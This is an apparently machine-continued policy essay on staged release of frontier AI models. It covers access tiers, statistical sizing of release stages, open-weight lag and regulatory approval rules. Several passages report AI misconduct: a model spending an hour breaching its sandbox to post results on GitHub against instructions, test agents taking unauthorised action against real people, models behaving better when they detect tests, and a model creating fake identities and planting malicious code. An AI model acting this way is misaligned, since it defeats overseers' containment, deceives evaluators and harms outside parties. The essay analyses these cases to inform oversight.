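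Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it said it would first try new safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model that posed less risk. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in June, less than three months after the first release, the company opened a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology. The organisations with earlier access got Mythos 5. US government restrictions that month interrupted access to both models and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

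Anthropic still has two product lines, but *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public gets it with safeguards that intervene on risky tasks, while vetted security and life-science users get fewer restrictions. The staged release therefore ended with everyone having the model but only some people having all its functions. A staging law should allow this outcome, because otherwise a developer might have to choose between withholding a whole model and releasing its most dangerous functions to everyone.

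OpenAI admitted more people from the start. It introduced identity-checked access for security work in February 2026, and in April it was expanding this to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) objects to deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves" and prefers objective criteria such as identity verification. OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, to a smaller set of vetted security firms and researchers.

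A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access with worked examples. Ordinary GPT‑5.5 refused or offered defensive help when asked to write an exploit for a published flaw. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live target. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber built a workflow for attacking live targets and tried it on a vulnerable test service.

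In August, OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work. It also tested how many of a set of highly sensitive requests each kind of user could get completed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports a rate of 1.5% for ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.0% for Blue members using the same model, and 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use. For these requests, Blue barely differs from public access, and almost all of the increase in risk comes with Red. A regulator should therefore ask for this kind of measurement at each tier, because it can tell little about the size of each step from the tiers' names and number.

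OpenAI set separate release schedules for GPT-6 Astra and its most advanced cybersecurity functions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of Daybreak organisations got the model first, with paying customers and developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI said the cybersecurity functions would go to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. A gap of a few days can reveal crashes and obvious failures, but little misuse that takes planning.

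Both companies also want to see what their early users do. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Mythos data for 30 days by default, with exceptions for some security customers. OpenAI may restrict its permissive models where it keeps no data. A staging law could reasonably require early users to let the developer see how they use the model, because the developer learns little from the stage otherwise.

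Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* distinguishes internal, limited, controlled, closed and open deployment, and Meta chooses among them when it plans a model. Controlled deployment gives the model to a set percentage of a product's users before wide release. If the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than its predecessors, Meta assesses it first and publishes what it learned at wide release. If Meta chooses the users at random, this method avoids the weakness of relying on trusted partners, because a random 1% of the public includes about 1% of its fraudsters.

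Google DeepMind's safety framework is based on capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the framework's definition of "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A company can use such levels to decide when it needs safeguards. To turn them into stages, a law would have to limit users or functions at each level.

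### Internal use as the first stage

A developer's own staff are a model's first users. They often work with it before its safeguards are complete, and they may connect it to valuable systems. The breach of Hugging Face described earlier shows how harm can begin at this stage, and limits on outside users could not have prevented it. According to Fortune (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model that the company has never named played a key part in the breach, and OpenAI did not learn of it for a week. OpenAI then paused new training for two weeks, added monitoring of its agents and isolated its test environments more strictly.

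The lightest legal rule for internal use would require reports. Meta says it will regularly assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when that is. A stronger rule would require safeguards once the model reaches a dangerous level. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, does this for Critical capabilities, which need safeguards during development whatever the plans for release. But this works only if somebody tests the model early enough to notice that it has reached that level. The fixed waiting period that annawang proposed avoids that problem, but it would delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones.

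The remaining option is to stage internal use. Researchers would first run the model in an isolated environment with no internet access, then a small team would use it on real work with every action logged, and only then would the rest of the company get it. Internal stages would have addressed what went wrong at OpenAI more directly than a report or a waiting period. But Meta observes that the tightest limits on access to a model's weights are incompatible with continuing to develop it, because development needs a broader team. A law should therefore restrict the model's connections to the outside world before it restricts the number of researchers.

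### Open weights as the last stage

Publishing the weights ends the developer's control, so a developer that wants to publish them can stage only what comes before. It could first host the model for a set period, but it would have to keep the weights secure in the meantime. Stability AI tried this with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer could also let only approved researchers download the weights. She considers this an unreliable technical control because people share files with colleagues, though it still creates some barrier. Or the developer could follow the GPT-2 pattern and publish a smaller version while it hosts the large one.

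Developers and researchers who favour open weights have several objections to withholding them. The most prominent, which Solaiman describes in a paper she wrote at Hugging Face, is that closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies, which decide who may use a system and shape its development around their interests. Meta argues that open release lets the wider community inspect and assess models independently, and hosted access does limit what outside researchers can examine. The Gradient's essay *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, written during the GPT-2 dispute, argues that suppressing access is right for only some dangerous technologies, and that language models like GPT-2 were not among them.

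These critics can cite the recent Hugging Face breach. A security specialist quoted by Infosecurity Magazine said the company's responders could not use frontier models during the incident, a problem he thought Daybreak Blue had since fixed. The responders would not have needed anyone's permission to use an open model.

These are good reasons to give outside researchers and defenders generous access, and to let developers publish weights quickly when a model adds little to what people can already download. They are less convincing as reasons to publish the weights of a model with a new and dangerous ability. A developer can give verified researchers special access to a hosted model and withdraw it if granting it was a mistake, but it cannot withdraw a downloaded copy. Solaiman notes that downloading also makes it easier to disable safety controls such as content filters.

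The decision to publish weights should therefore be separate from the decision to open general access, even for a model that has done well in public use. Months of safe hosted use show mainly that the model is safe with its filters and monitoring in place. The developer also needs to test what the model can do once someone has removed those protections and fine-tuned it for harm. Meta already plans to update its published risk report when it moves a model from closed to open release. A law could require that update early enough for a regulator to respond before the weights are published.

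### Three stages for the hypothetical model

The hypothetical model is hosted, and its developer has no immediate plan to publish the weights. After staged internal use, it would pass through these limits.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 chosen organisations | 2,000 verified organisations | General public |
| Volume | 1 million sessions in 30 days | 20 million sessions in 60 days | 400 million sessions a month |
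| Tools and autonomy | Isolated systems; a person approves every outside action | Customers' own systems; a person approves irreversible actions | Wider use of tools that worked safely in stage 2 |
| Most sensitive functions | A few expert testers | Users verified for that work | Users verified for that work |
| Fine-tuning | None | A few hundred organisations, from day 31 | Open, with checks on the training data |
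| Weights | Closed | Closed | Closed unless a separate decision allows release |

Twenty organisations are few enough for the developer to know a responsible person at each and speak to them every week. Reports every four weeks, as in the GPT-2 agreement, would be too slow, since the first would arrive near the end of the stage. The developer should not choose the twenty alone, because it might prefer friendly customers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" pick early users, which would widen the range of uses and protect auditors who fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. For this model, the board might choose fifteen ordinary users from different industries and five teams of paid attackers.

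A million sessions over 30 days is about 33,000 a day. If automatic checks flag one session in a thousand, one or two people can carefully read all 33 or so flagged each day. The law should also cap each organisation's share of sessions, perhaps at a tenth. Without a cap, one bank could run 800,000 of the million sessions, and the stage would mostly test how that bank uses the model.

In stage 2 the number of organisations grows a hundredfold but total use only twentyfold, so the variety of users increases faster than the exposure to harm. Verifying 2,000 organisations is plausible, given that OpenAI was already planning for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The developer would need a team to read the flagged sessions, which would number about 330 a day. Fine-tuning begins on day 31, so the developer has a month of evidence about the new users before it adds that function.

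General access, in stage 3, brings more than 13 million sessions a day and, if the same share is flagged, over 13,000 flagged sessions. That is too many for people to read, so the automatic checks have to be reliable by then. Stage 2 is the last chance to compare those checks with human judgement on a manageable number of cases. Stage 3 also admits the first unverified users. The developer could open it to a random 1% of accounts first. At average use, those accounts would produce about 4 million sessions a month, fewer than in stage 2 but from a much more representative public.

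## How large and how long each stage should be

The limits for the hypothetical model depended partly on practical matters, such as how many flagged sessions a person can read in a day. A stage must also be large enough that completing it without serious incidents justifies the next stage.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose that each use of a model causes a serious incident with probability p, and that uses are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that n uses all pass without incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a fairly high p can still have a clean record by luck. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give such luck less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

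(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n uses without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

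If the next stage has k times as many uses as this one, it could have up to 3k incidents (kn uses at a rate of 3/n) even if this stage had no recorded incidents. If the developer detects only a share d of incidents, the bound on the true rate rises to 3/(dn) and the number of possible incidents to 3k/d.

Stage 1 of the hypothetical model has 1 million sessions. If the developer sees no serious incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million. Stage 2 is 20 times as large, so it could have up to 60 incidents, or 120 if the developer detects only half of them. As a check on the 60, if that many incidents fell at random among the 21 million sessions of both stages, the chance that none would fall in the first million is (20/21)⁶⁰, or just over 5%.

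The fault in the earlier example, which does harm once in 5 million sessions, has only an 18% chance of appearing in stage 1. In stage 2 it would cause four incidents on average and has a 98% chance of appearing. A developer that sees four incidents in 20 million sessions can expect about 80 a month at general access. This estimate multiplies the incident rate by the number of sessions, the same method *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses to turn test results into expected failures. But the true rate may be higher. A model that averaged 9.15 incidents per 20 million sessions would still produce four or fewer 5% of the time, and it would cause about 183 a month at general access.

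| Serious incidents seen in stage 2 | Best estimate per month at general access | 95% upper bound | Upper bound if the developer detects half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Depends on other evidence | 60 | 120 |
| 1 | 20 | 95 | 190 |
| 2 | 40 | 126 | 252 |
| 4 | 80 | 183 | 366 |

(The best estimates assume full detection, and would double at 50%.)

These upper bounds are not forecasts. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information instead. A regulator should therefore use the upper bound to limit the next stage, but shouldn't tell the public to expect 60 incidents when earlier tests point to five.

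However rare a fault is, a stage must be large enough for it to occur three times on average to give the developer a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer detects only half of the occurrences, the average must be six. If society can't accept three occurrences of some harm, deploying the model isn't an acceptable way to discover it, whatever the size of the stage.

### The same calculation for cars and aircraft

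Safety engineers already use this method for self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles these cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, all of which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same fleet would need about 500 years and 11 billion miles to show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

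Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before public use. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot studies, and regulation designed from the start to produce new knowledge and respond to it. An AI company accumulates uses much faster than a test fleet accumulates miles. At general access, the hypothetical model would reach 275 million sessions in three weeks. But the public would already have the model by then, so the regulator needs enough evidence from the much smaller earlier stages.

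Less serious events happen more often, so they can supply evidence sooner. In the RAND calculation, cars need only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about two months, to show that they match the human rate of reported injuries. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) argues that developers should also respond to near misses, because correcting their causes can build confidence faster than losses occur. For an AI model, a near miss might be a dangerous answer that a filter blocked before it reached the user. If ten near misses occur for every serious incident, a million sessions without either would lower the number of serious incidents possible in stage 2 from 60 to six. That ratio is an assumption, and it may change once attackers start using the model.

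*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each request is to draw out an unwanted behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to project how the risk will grow with use. A developer could track that maximum during a stage and forecast how much longer the release could continue at low risk, without waiting for harm.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that aircraft certifiers initially need enough confidence in a type's safety only for its first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for its whole life. Those months then provide evidence for a larger fleet.

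*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how large each such step can be. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% sure that the next stage will pass without a single mishap. If that stage is as large as the record so far, the regulator must have been 82% sure, before the record began, that the system had no dangerous fault. For a stage five times as large, the figure is 92%, and for the hypothetical model's step of 20, the same formula gives about 94%. A clean stage 1 would then guarantee a rise in confidence of only about one percentage point, and the rest would have to come from testing. Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could have such confidence in a complex system based on machine learning, except perhaps for short periods. A record of use is therefore weak support for expansion when even one incident would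 be too many.

### Where the arithmetic breaks

The rule of three assumes that p is the same for every use. Attackers raise it by rewording a request until the model complies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful queries 25 times and found that rewording could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A million ordinary sessions may never include a wording that works, but once someone finds and posts one, thousands of people can use it the same day.

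Persistence also matters in tasks with several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task, and that failed all ten tries at each milestone in testing. If every failure sent it back to the start, the agent could make at least 169 tries at single milestones in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If it kept its progress, it could make only 10. A stage should therefore limit how often one account can retry a blocked task, as well as total sessions.

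Trusted partners cause the opposite problem, because they seldom attempt the misuse regulators worry about. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) estimated how much safe driving in one set of conditions counts as evidence of safety in another. In its worked example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios replaced only about 120 in the new conditions, even though the new conditions had fewer adverse situations. At the same ratio, 20 million clean sessions by verified organisations would count as 2.4 million by the public, and the upper bound on incidents at general access would rise from 60 a month to 500. For fraud, the partners' sessions could count for even less.

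Evidence from ordinary users carries over better to general release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had OpenAI's next model write the next reply. Their forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour that occurred in 35 per 100,000 conversations, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Most of the large errors came from imperfect simulation, such as unrealistic tools, rather than from changes in what users asked. This supports admitting a random 1% of the public before everyone else. It doesn't show that twenty companies can stand in for the public, because the study excluded business accounts and API traffic. The study also couldn't detect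 new kinds of misbehaviour rarer than about 0.003%, a rate that would mean 12,000 cases a month for the hypothetical model at general access.

Uses are often not independent either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) notes that failures tend to cluster, as when a self-driving car enters conditions that cause one mistake after another. In some of the paper's scenarios, a run with no failures gives less confidence than a run with a few, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering. Clustering matters for AI models because a company may send the same kind of request thousands of times a day. If the risk depends mainly on how each company has set up the model, stage 1 provides only 20 observations, one per company, instead of a million. If all 20 are clean, the upper bound on the share of dangerous setups is 14%,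 so up to 280 of the 2,000 organisations in stage 2 could have one. A law should therefore require a minimum number of different users as well as sessions.

Repeated attempts make errors more likely. A model whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean stage, but if the developer can repeat the stage, the chance of passing within five tries is 23%. The risk also rises when officials check growing data every week and widen access on the first good result. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stipulate that an acceptance rule chosen after seeing results needs its own calibration. One simple correction is to fix the number of checks in advance and divide the 5% among them. With five checks, each gets 1%, and the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, so a clean stage needs about 50% more sessions.

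The count also becomes unreliable if the model changes. Bishop and colleagues treat past safety as evidence of future safety only if neither the system nor its use has changed, or if someone can show that the change did not reduce safety. A developer that retrains its model halfway through stage 2 should therefore start counting again, unless it can show that the retraining did not reduce safety. The developer also needs a new count to prove that a correction worked.

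### How long a stage can usefully last

At general-access traffic, the hypothetical model would reach stage 1's million sessions in under two hours, so the number of sessions alone cannot justify a 30-day stage. The stage also has to give users time to discover what the model can do, and victims and investigators time to notice harm. If incidents take ten days to be discovered, on day 30 the developer has full information about only the first 20 days, or roughly 667,000 sessions. The number of incidents still possible in stage 2 therefore rises from 60 to 90. The developer can avoid this by keeping access at the same level for ten more days before anyone decides whether to begin stage 2.

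Rates of misbehaviour also vary over time. Williams and colleagues found that these rates often changed more over one model's lifetime than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. A stage of several weeks is more likely to include that variation than one of several days.

As with GPT-2, restrictions on misuse work only until people can download an equally capable model, so a stage should last no longer than that. Estimates of how long that takes vary with the ability measured and the test used.

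| Estimate | Ability | How far open weights lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | General | About 2–3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

*How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models by their scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It finds that open models lag by 2 to 3.5 months, down from almost ten months for a model released in December 2024. Epoch AI calculated its general figure from an index that combines many benchmarks. Its *Open-weight models* gives the longer lag in cybersecurity and ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model in that field. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*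 that the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. A regulator should therefore use private tests. It should also test the particular ability that worries it, because an average across all abilities could overstate or understate the lag by months.

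Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models has made the argument over restricting Anthropic's Mythos pointless. He is right about abilities that open models already have. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. But a six-month lead on a newer ability still gives defenders time to find and repair flaws, if they use it.

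The lead over open models starts when any company first releases the capability. If a competitor released an equivalent model two months ago and open models lag by six months, restrictions against misuse will be useful for about four more months. The competitor's release doesn't expose anyone to faults specific to the new model, so the regulator may still want traffic to increase gradually to find those faults, even after it has dropped the limits on who can use the model.

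### Choosing k and the duration

So far k has compared whole stages. A better measure for setting limits is the use that would occur before a correction took effect, divided by the use already on record. If the law tolerates at most A serious incidents in that time, the limit after a clean record is

k ≤ A × d / 3

The 3 in the rule of three rises to 4.7 after one incident, 6.3 after two and 9.2 after four. The evidence should come from users similar to those about to get access, and if it doesn't, it should count for less.

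Suppose the law tolerates 30 incidents of a moderately serious kind, the developer detects half of them, and a correction takes ten days. Then k can be at most 5. Stage 2 has about 333,000 sessions a day, so 3.3 million would occur before a correction. That is 3.3 times as many as in stage 1, which is within the limit if the first 20 organisations resemble the next 2,000. General access would bring 133 million sessions in ten days, 6.7 times as many as in stage 2, which is too large a step even if verified organisations behaved like the public.

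The developer could instead start with the random 1% of accounts suggested earlier, which gives 4 million sessions in 30 days. If those are clean, it could allow 20 million over the next ten days. That is 2 million a day, or about 15% of full traffic. About 12 days at that rate would bring the total to the 27 million sessions needed for full access. Including the first two stages, the whole release would take about 132 days, or 172 with a ten-day wait for late reports at the end of each of the four steps.

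The longer schedule just fits within the six-to-seven-month lead that Epoch AI found for cybersecurity. It is far too long for misuse that needs only general ability, where the lead is two to four months. For such misuse, the regulator would have to shorten the early stages, accept more risk or rely on other evidence. The developer can also speed up the release by improving its monitoring and repairs. If it halves its repair time, the same limit allows twice the daily traffic.

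For very severe harms, the formula gives a different answer. If the law tolerates one incident and the developer detects half of incidents, k can be at most one-sixth, so the use before a correction would have to be much smaller than the use already on record. Because a clean record could not justify wider access, the developer would have to justify it with tests and safeguards.

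## Setting the conditions for moving to the next stage

A release condition has to specify which test results and other evidence the developer must produce, who judges them, and what happens if the judgement is late.

### What a regulator can ask to see

Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to certify AI models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, would have testers look for the worst a model can do with any technique available to its future users. In stage 2 the hypothetical model can work in customers' own systems, so tests in stage 1's isolated systems would leave out the most important change. If the next stage allows fine-tuning, the testers have to fine-tune the model too.

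Tests of safeguards measure how hard it is to bypass the model's filters and training. They are most useful when the result is a number, such as the hours an expert needed to bypass them or the share of forbidden requests that succeeded. The testers should come from outside the company, and their pay should not depend on what they find. The Institute for Security and Technology raises the same concern about safety audits, where the company being audited hires and pays the auditor.

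Testing has risks of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that during a routine test of hacking ability, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what the models could do in the wrong hands. A law that requires tests should also require testers, including government ones, to contain those tests.

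The previous stage provides evidence that tests can't provide. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving limited internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one task, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour.

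OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited access. This is good evidence that a small release stage can reveal problems that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the replays were few and the company assessed its own results.

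A safety case combines all this evidence into a structured argument that the risk is acceptable in a particular setting. Engineers already write safety cases for railways, submarines and aircraft. *Certified Safe* suggests laying out the argument as a tree. The top claim might be that giving the model to 2,000 verified organisations will not materially help anyone attack a power grid. The branches divide this claim by type of threat or user until each part is small enough to support with a test, so a reviewer can see where evidence is missing.

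The tree also shows how quickly confidence falls. If the main claim depends on four independent branches and the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 81% sure of the whole. With layered safeguards, multiplying can overstate safety. If three safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten and fail independently, one request in a thousand gets through all three. But if the same disguise defeats all three, one in ten gets through. A developer that multiplies the three rates should have to show that outside attackers tested the safeguards together.

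Lawmakers also have to decide how much of this to specify in advance. Schuett and colleagues distinguish principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", from rules that prescribe a particular test. Rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles under close oversight, then adding rules as regulators learn, partly because they think regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed requirements. A staging law can set numbers of users, sessions and days by rule from the start. The safety case has to be judged against a principle for now, because nobody can yet write a complete list of tests that would prove a model safe.

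### When a model recognises the test

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test resembles Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road, and regulators learned of this when an employee defied his supervisors and told them. Unlike Volkswagen, an AI developer may not know that its product behaves differently during tests.

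Suppose that one in ten models submitted for release is unsafe, and that a test fails 80% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. A model that passes has about a 2% chance of being unsafe. If unsafe models recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do, the test catches about 40% of them, and the chance that a passing model is unsafe rises to more than 6%. If they always recognise it, that chance is about 10%, roughly the same as before the test.

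Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on the model's awareness of being tested. The update also clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training. This matters to a regulator because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere.

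Bad results are also hard to interpret. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) describes simulations in which AISI found that GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and slipped malicious code into open-source projects, and made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Robert Kirk, who leads the AISI team that tests for such behaviour, found the results concerning even though the model often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, because it was uncertain of this and also attacked targets that it had described as real. A release condition should therefore count failures in full even when the model shows signs of recognising the test, but give less credit for a pass when it does.

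Tests are more informative when a model can't easily tell them from real use, and researchers have built simulated coding tasks that several leading models could not reliably tell apart from it. A regulator can also keep some tests secret and change them often. Passing such tests still does not prove that a model will behave well when the stakes are real, so a model with dangerous abilities should have safeguards that can contain it even if it misbehaves.

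### Four ways to decide

The same evidence can lead to different outcomes depending on who has to act, so the default (what happens if the regulator does nothing) is as important as the regulator's formal powers.

| Rule | If the regulator does nothing | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The developer decides and publishes its reasons | The release goes ahead | The developer sets the standard and can lower it |
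| The developer notifies the regulator | The release goes ahead on the planned date | The regulator may learn of a danger that it cannot stop |
| The release proceeds unless the regulator objects in time | The release goes ahead at the deadline | An overloaded regulator lets models through unexamined |
| Nothing proceeds without approval | The model stays at its current stage | A slow or overcautious regulator holds back a safe model |

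American law on frontier AI mostly follows the first rule. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. The company makes the release decision itself and explains how.

Companies sometimes set demanding conditions for themselves. OpenAI added a test of whether a model is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers and users intend, and the result can block the model from internal use. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, was on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment.

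The clearest case of a company keeping to its own release condition is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but said on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour. According to Jackson, the model was also more prone to deception than earlier ones. OpenAI risked losing customers by keeping to the condition, as the decision came the day before its developer conference and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

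Jackson nevertheless argues that no private company should make this decision. A rival might exploit the delay, and companies that are behind have even stronger reasons to ignore a bad result. Companies can also rewrite their own conditions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after Astra came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability. The change may well have made the rules stricter, since the new monitoring alone adds about 20% in computing overhead, but a company that can change its own rules under pressure could also loosen them.

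OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It had said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on GPT-6.1's base model while it worked on the failings. If it did so here, the improvement had to come from later training or from safeguards around the model. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for research, internal use and external release. They include training without an internet connection and a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

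Such protections limit the damage a disobedient model can do, but they aren't evidence that it has become more obedient. A law could require the developer to rerun every test that the earlier version failed, against the same threshold, and give the regulator both sets of results. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the developer improved the model or lowered the threshold.

### Access and evaluation without a veto

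Notification gives a regulator time to prepare, and it is more useful if the regulator can also examine the model. A bill from Senator Mark Warner in September 2026 would require access 45 days before release, compared with 30 days in the federal government's voluntary review. Senator Ted Cruz objected to the bill. Forty-five days is longer than the hypothetical model's first stage, so examiners could do serious work in that time. For access to serve as a release condition, the statute must also specify which findings would stop the release and who would act on them.

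OpenAI's June 2026 framework, which the Institute for Security and Technology marked up provision by provision, would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a release, and a missed deadline would let the developer go ahead without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

OpenAI defends this arrangement by arguing that several evaluators are better than one gatekeeper, and that an evaluation should not discourage companies from releasing models in steps. The institute agrees that avoiding a single government censor has value, but objects that for the worst harms, neither publishing a warning nor paying damages afterwards prevents the event. The deadline makes this worse because the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest. The institute suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or changing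 the default, for instance to a time-limited extension.

The proposal does not define "severe risk", and there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control. These deeper problems would also affect an agency with a veto. CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it evaluates. The institute points out that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, so it would accept technical help from industry but have the public body write the final method.

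A rule that lets a release proceed unless the regulator objects gives the regulator a veto, but it has the same problem with workload. Suppose five developers each bring four models a year to three release decisions, making 60 decisions. If a team of examiners needs 20 working days for each, it can complete about 12 a year, and the agency needs five teams. With three teams, 24 releases would go ahead unexamined. Developers could add to the backlog by all filing at once or by filing incomplete evidence, so the review period should start only when the file is complete. Drug regulators use this kind of rule for trials, which may begin after 30 days unless the regulator stops them.

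Requiring approval means that a model stays at its current stage until officials let it advance. The danger is that officials may keep asking for more evidence, because they are blamed for harm they allowed but seldom for benefits they delayed. Approval without published criteria is worse. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that when the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, it wanted access approved customer by customer.

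Staging makes an approval rule easier to accept. If a regulator fails to decide on a single release, nobody gets the model, but if it fails to decide on stage 2, the first 20 organisations keep using the model and the developer keeps collecting evidence.

### Certification step by step

*Certified Safe* works out the approval option in the most detail. It describes a hypothetical federal agency that would oversee each model through five phases, with a gate the developer must pass to leave each of the first four.

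1. Ideation. The developer consults the agency informally about its plans and reports how much computation it intends to use. Only models above 10²⁶ operations continue, although the agency can make exceptions for unusual designs.
2. Before training. A board of agency officials and independent experts takes over. The developer submits the model's design, a training timetable, its safety measures, its security arrangements, and forecasts of what the model will be able to do at several points in training. If the board can verify these, the agency authorises training.
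3. Training. The developer tests saved versions of the model and compares the results with its forecasts. If abilities grow faster than forecast, it has to revise the forecasts and perhaps strengthen security, and in extreme cases the board can pause training. Meanwhile, the agency writes the list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment for each.
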